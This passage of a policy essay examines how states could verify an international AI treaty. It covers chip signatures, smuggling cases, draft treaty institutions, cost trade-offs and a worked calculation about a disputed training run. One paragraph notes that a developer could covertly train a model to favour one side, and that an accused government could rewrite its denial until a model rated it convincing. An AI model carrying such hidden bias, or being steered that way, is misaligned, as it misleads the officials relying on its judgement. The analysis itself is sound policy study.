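Members could reduce their dependence on the manufacturer by putting the verification functions in a small separate processor with a public design. Ansari mentions two existing open designs for security chips, OpenTitan and Caliptra. A university in a small state could study such a design and publish any flaws it found. The university still wouldn't know whether the factory had followed the design, so members would have to take apart randomly chosen finished chips. Norway and Britain used a similar precaution when they let inspectors swap and dismantle modules of their radiation detector.

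Devices outside the chip would be easier to audit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and sign their own measurements. These devices reveal less about the computation, but an electronics laboratory without any AI specialists could test them.

Signatures may be most useful to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a US indictment from 2026 alleging that three men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers. An inspector could miss this by reading labels, but would catch it by switching on a server and requesting a signature from its chips. Avellar and Grunewald also propose ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs, so removing a few more would be a small burden. A treaty's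 secretariat could do the same through an office in each host state, with a technician who could recognise a fake.

### AI systems as analysts

An AI system might also do some of the expert's reading. The delegate could give a language model the secretariat's report and ask it to repeat the calculation and list the assumptions. A good model would probably identify that the result depended on the 60% utilisation figure, and using the model would cost almost nothing compared with an engineer's salary. Avellar and Grunewald expect language models to automate much of the document review in export controls. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival states could let a mutually trusted AI system examine secret material and release only its conclusion, though they acknowledge that this depends on favourable progress in AI.

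The best models come from companies in the United States and China, the countries an AI treaty would mainly inspect. If the ministry used such a model over the internet, the company running it could see what the delegate suspected, and its government might press it to change the answers. The ministry could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But the developer could still have trained the model to favour one side in certain disputes, and even specialists might not find the bias. The accused government could also download the same model and rewrite its denial until the model rated it convincing.

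Using models from rival countries would help, as long as the ministry did not disclose which ones. The ministry could also test the models on old reports with errors inserted. Models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

The delegate needs to trust a model less if she asks it for something others can check. If it calculated that the estimate fell below the cap at 40% utilisation, an engineer at a local university could confirm the arithmetic within minutes and say which figure was more realistic. But she would have no more reason to believe an unsupported output that the accused government was lying than to believe an ally who refused to show the evidence.

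## Must every member be able to check for an agreement to hold?

Many governments will never employ an engineer who can redo a secretariat's calculations, and some people conclude that a worldwide AI agreement cannot work until they do. They argue that states join an agreement and stay in it only if they trust it, that states trust only what they can check, and that checking limits on AI takes expertise. The Lowy Institute supports part of this argument, warning that signatories who cannot verify compliance have an incentive to assume the others are cheating and to cheat too.

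### Do states join only what they can trust?

Membership figures suggest that not every member needs to be able to check compliance. Trust & Verify (2025), the newsletter of the London verification group VERTIC, counts 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, one fewer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it but then broke it with a large secret programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. A treaty nobody can verify may therefore attract almost every state and still fail to restrain one of the most dangerous.

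States had many reasons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had little to do with verifying compliance. South Korea ratified it in 1975 under American pressure, and Ukraine joined in 1994 in return for security assurances. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to impose the treaty on other states because both gained from keeping the number of nuclear powers small. Members also received help with peaceful nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly attract states by sharing safe AI applications.

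The treaty even survived the discovery in 1991 that Iraq, a member, had hidden a weapons programme from the IAEA. No member left in response. France and China joined the following year, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

Most of these states had no nuclear weapons programme, so they gave up little by joining, even if others cheated. Most countries would also give up little at first under a cap on large training runs, because they have no developer near the limit. The United States and China would give up far more and would want strong evidence first. The first premise is therefore most convincing for the two states that already have the best means of checking. Host states such as Malaysia are an exception, since they could lose a lot of investment under a treaty and have few specialists.

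The second premise leaves out that states can rely on someone else's check. In 2018, at least 67 states without a designated chemical laboratory voted to give the OPCW's secretariat more power. Suppose five members of an AI treaty have competent teams, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious error in a report. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 97%. The other members benefit without having their own teams, as long as they believe a member that reports an error.

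Members without a full team may have good reason not to trust other states' checks. If all five teams belong to allies of the accuser, the absence of an objection proves little. A capable state may also falsely claim to have found an error, as Russia probably did over the Salisbury samples. Members without a full team therefore still need enough knowledge to recognise a valid objection, and they need there to be competent teams in more than one political camp. This is much less demanding than requiring every member to have its own experts.

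The third premise is mostly true, although anyone could have noticed that Colin Powell misquoted an intercepted call. But a country's expertise is not always available to its government. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. The main federal agency for testing AI has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. According to a Slovenian version of the article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, some Chinese agencies lack the technical capacity to assess frontier models, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to those models. Both governments could recruit or compel experts more easily than a small state, but they would also have work to do before they could verify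 a treaty.

### What members need expertise for

A treaty's text determines who receives data, who may inspect and who votes. A government can sign with only a lawyer's advice, but a delegation without a technical adviser may give away rights it later needs. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, concludes that a successful verification system takes both technical and diplomatic expertise. VCDNP held a workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from all the UN's regional groups. A similar course on AI could prepare many small delegations at modest cost.

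A low cap on computing power would subject more states to inspection than it first appears. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which a university could own. The university's government would have to update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Technicians and customs officers could do most of this. However, the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, and requires each member to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields. Officials at that agency would need to understand AI research well enough to recognise what the treaty forbids.

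A lack of expertise does the most harm when a state has to judge an accusation, and there may be little time to find help. Scher and colleagues would give an accused government five days to explain itself. A ministry that began looking for a specialist on the first day would probably not have hired one by the time the explanation arrived.

**Enforcing a verdict.** Enforcement depends on trade and force much more than on AI expertise. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make an agreement effective without every country joining. A small state would contribute by refusing to trade with the offender. This might lose it money, and its parliament would want to know why. Being able to judge the evidence therefore matters for enforcement too, even though imposing the sanction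 takes no technical skill.

### Five views of who should do the checking

Some researchers would start with the United States and China. Shih and colleagues examine how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that each can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without naive trust. The paper proposes combining checks of narrow claims with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

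In a bilateral arrangement, each government would probably collect and analyse evidence about the other and judge for itself. This is the simplest option, because both have the skills and few others would need access to secrets. But the rest of the world would learn only what the two chose to publish. Even this arrangement is some way off. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the September dialogue between the two countries came without any agreement to slow development, while more than 20 countries asked to explore an international institution.

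Scher and colleagues propose such an institution but leave most of the power with the United States and China. Members would collect evidence with their own intelligence services and inspectors, and a central technical body would combine it with members' declarations. The body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but would not have to share it with other members. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would decide whether someone had broken the agreement. It could invite other members to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would not vote.

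Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it can decide quickly and that the two powers will have an outsized say anyway. Both points are reasonable, but the veto means the draft protects other members least against the two states most able to train a dangerous model. Those members would have to hope that each power would expose the other's cheating, by leaving the agreement if necessary.

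*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes a coalition that would form without either superpower, once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The coalition would restrict trade with outsiders that pursued dangerous research, with agreed penalties that rose to full economic isolation. Europe, Japan and South Korea would have some leverage because the American technology industry, as Brookings notes, depends on their chipmaking equipment, materials and memory.

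To meet the population threshold, the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries, because the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia together have only about 9% of the world's people. It would therefore have to include states without strong AI institutes. Yet all its members would have to impose penalties at the same time, which requires them to agree that someone has crossed a line.

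The proposal would take its verification rules from Articles IV to IX of a treaty like the one by Scher and colleagues. But Article IV relies on American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs, and Article IX has the same two governments interview researchers. A coalition without the US and China would have to supply its own inspectors. Article X, which sets up the pooling of intelligence, is not among the borrowed articles. Washington could also offer individual members better terms to leave. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling countries in Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Reuters reported the draft in August but could not establish whether it would be sent.

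The Lowy Institute would give a leading role to states without frontier developers. A verifier with its own developers might be lenient with them or use inspections to learn a rival's methods. Australia has none to favour, though Lowy concedes that Beijing is unlikely to trust it as much as Washington does, because of Australia's alliance with the United States. Lowy therefore recommends that Australia contribute to a multilateral body, whose members would presumably keep the final judgement.

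Lowy's argument is persuasive about espionage but weaker about neutrality. Australia has 90 more data centres in development, and its government has an agreement with the American developer Anthropic on joint safety evaluations. A state with no frontier developers of its own can still have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with foreign ones. A team from several such states, including some closer to China, would be more credible than a team from any one of them.

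Chatham House, a London think tank, and Brookings both assume that most countries will depend on foreign AI. They write about access to technology rather than treaties, but their advice also applies to verification. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a state puts the terms in writing, keeps enough expertise at home to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, and preserves the ability to leave the arrangement. Brookings wants states to have enough capacity and choice to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

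For a treaty, this would mean letting a great power or secretariat collect and analyse most of the evidence, while the member kept a few people who could question that work and made its own judgement. The terms should cover what happens when the supplier of the evidence stops cooperating. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A ministry that relied on a single American model or briefing could lose access just as suddenly.

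### What the United Nations offers

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. It lets governments and others exchange experience, including on countries' lack of AI capacity.

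Neither body has a mandate to train treaty inspectors or analyse evidence against a particular state, and both deal only with non-military AI. The panel could still help by publishing background information that every delegation needs, such as typical utilisation figures for large training runs. A small state might also benefit from asking panel members to recommend an adviser.

### Ways to question the secretariat

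A treaty could give members without their own analysts several ways to test the secretariat's work. The costs below are rough illustrations that assume a specialist costs $200,000 a year and an H100 about $31,000, in line with the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s.

| Design | Illustrative cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send raw data to all members | $600,000 a year for each member that hires three analysts | Frontier states are likely to refuse, and every recipient could leak |
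| Have two extra centres repeat the analysis | $6 million a year for 30 staff, plus $62 million for 2,000 H100s | All centres may start from the same false data |
| Share experts within a region | $120,000 a year each, if ten states share six specialists | One mistake could mislead ten delegations |
| Second staff to the secretariat | $200,000 a year per person | The person may have to keep cases secret from the home government |
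| Let a member name an outside expert | $60,000 per case, for 30 days at $2,000 a day | The accused may reject the expert, and the member must know whom to choose |

Sending everyone the raw data gives members the most independence, but only if they can use it. If 180 governments each hired three analysts, together they would spend $108 million a year, and there might not be 540 suitable people to hire. Repeating the analysis in other centres costs less in total and protects members against a careless or biased secretariat. But members without experts would still receive only conclusions, and might not know what to do if the centres disagreed.

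Regional teams suit states that trust their neighbours and share their interests. A team's largest member would probably pay most of the cost and choose most of the experts, so the smaller members might come to depend on that regional power instead of on the United States.

Secondment is better for building capacity than for checking a particular case. A seconded engineer would learn how analysts write reports and where they make assumptions, and could use that knowledge back home. But while she works for the secretariat, she should not take instructions from her government. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows how quickly inspectors lose credibility when people suspect them of serving two employers.

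The right to name an expert imposes no burden until a member uses it. Scher and colleagues' rules for inspecting suspicious sites offer a possible model. Both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspectors, and the technical body helps keep lists of people they accept in advance. A treaty could keep a similar list of analysts whom any board member could call on, which would avoid a dispute over names in the week of a vote.

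### The delegate's vote

The secretariat assumed 60% utilisation to reach its estimate of 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the cap. The accused government still says the chips were serving customers.

Suppose the treaty sends every member the site's power record and the secretariat's calculation. The delegate asks an engineer at a university in her country to look at them. He starts by dividing the cap by what the chips could have done at top speed, which gives the utilisation that would bring a training run exactly to the cap:

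10^26 ÷ (1.73 × 10^26) = 58%

That is well above the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. At those rates, the disputed run would have reached 6.6 to 7.4 × 10^25 operations, at least a quarter below the cap.

The engineer also notices that the secretariat assumed 16-bit numbers. At the chips' higher 8-bit speed, 29% utilisation would reach the cap. The treaty determines whether those operations count in full. They do in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

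If the meter took readings often enough, the power record may show the rhythm of a training run. The delegate would then know that the government may well have lied when it denied training. But the record cannot show which number format the chips used, so the secretariat has not shown that the training exceeded the cap. The delegate should vote against the finding for now and ask for an inspection that establishes the number format. Every member has the same record, so she can send the engineer's calculation to the other delegations, and any of them with an engineer can check it.

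Now suppose the members receive no raw data, but the delegate may name an outside expert. She picks someone from the approved list who has managed large training runs. He travels to a neutral data centre, where he can read the operator's logs and re-run parts of the work but cannot take copies away.

The expert begins with the claim that the chips served customers. At top speed with 8-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 14 million of the 48 million available chip-hours. If the operator can prove that customers' requests used at least 35 million, too few were left for the run and the accusation fails. Otherwise, the question stays open.

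If the operator then admitted to a training run but claimed it was legal, the expert could read the number format and utilisation from the logs and re-run samples to test them. A 16-bit run at 41% utilisation would have used 7.1 × 10^25 operations, which the treaty allows. An 8-bit run at 31% would have used 1.07 × 10^26, which it forbids if every operation counts.

The delegate could then vote on the violation itself instead of asking for more evidence. But she would have only the expert's word and could not show other delegations what he saw, so they would have to trust him or send their own experts. If the accused government refused to admit him, she would have only the secretariat's report and a reason for suspicion. In either design, the records could still omit a hidden hall of chips.

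A different rule could make her decision easier. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires prior approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP and bans runs above 10^24. Under that rule, the disputed run would be a violation at either 40% or 60% utilisation, so she would need to establish only that the chips had trained a large model, and the engineer could use the power record to help her do that. But only members of the Executive Council would vote, and her country would not be a member unless the United States and China agreed to admit it.
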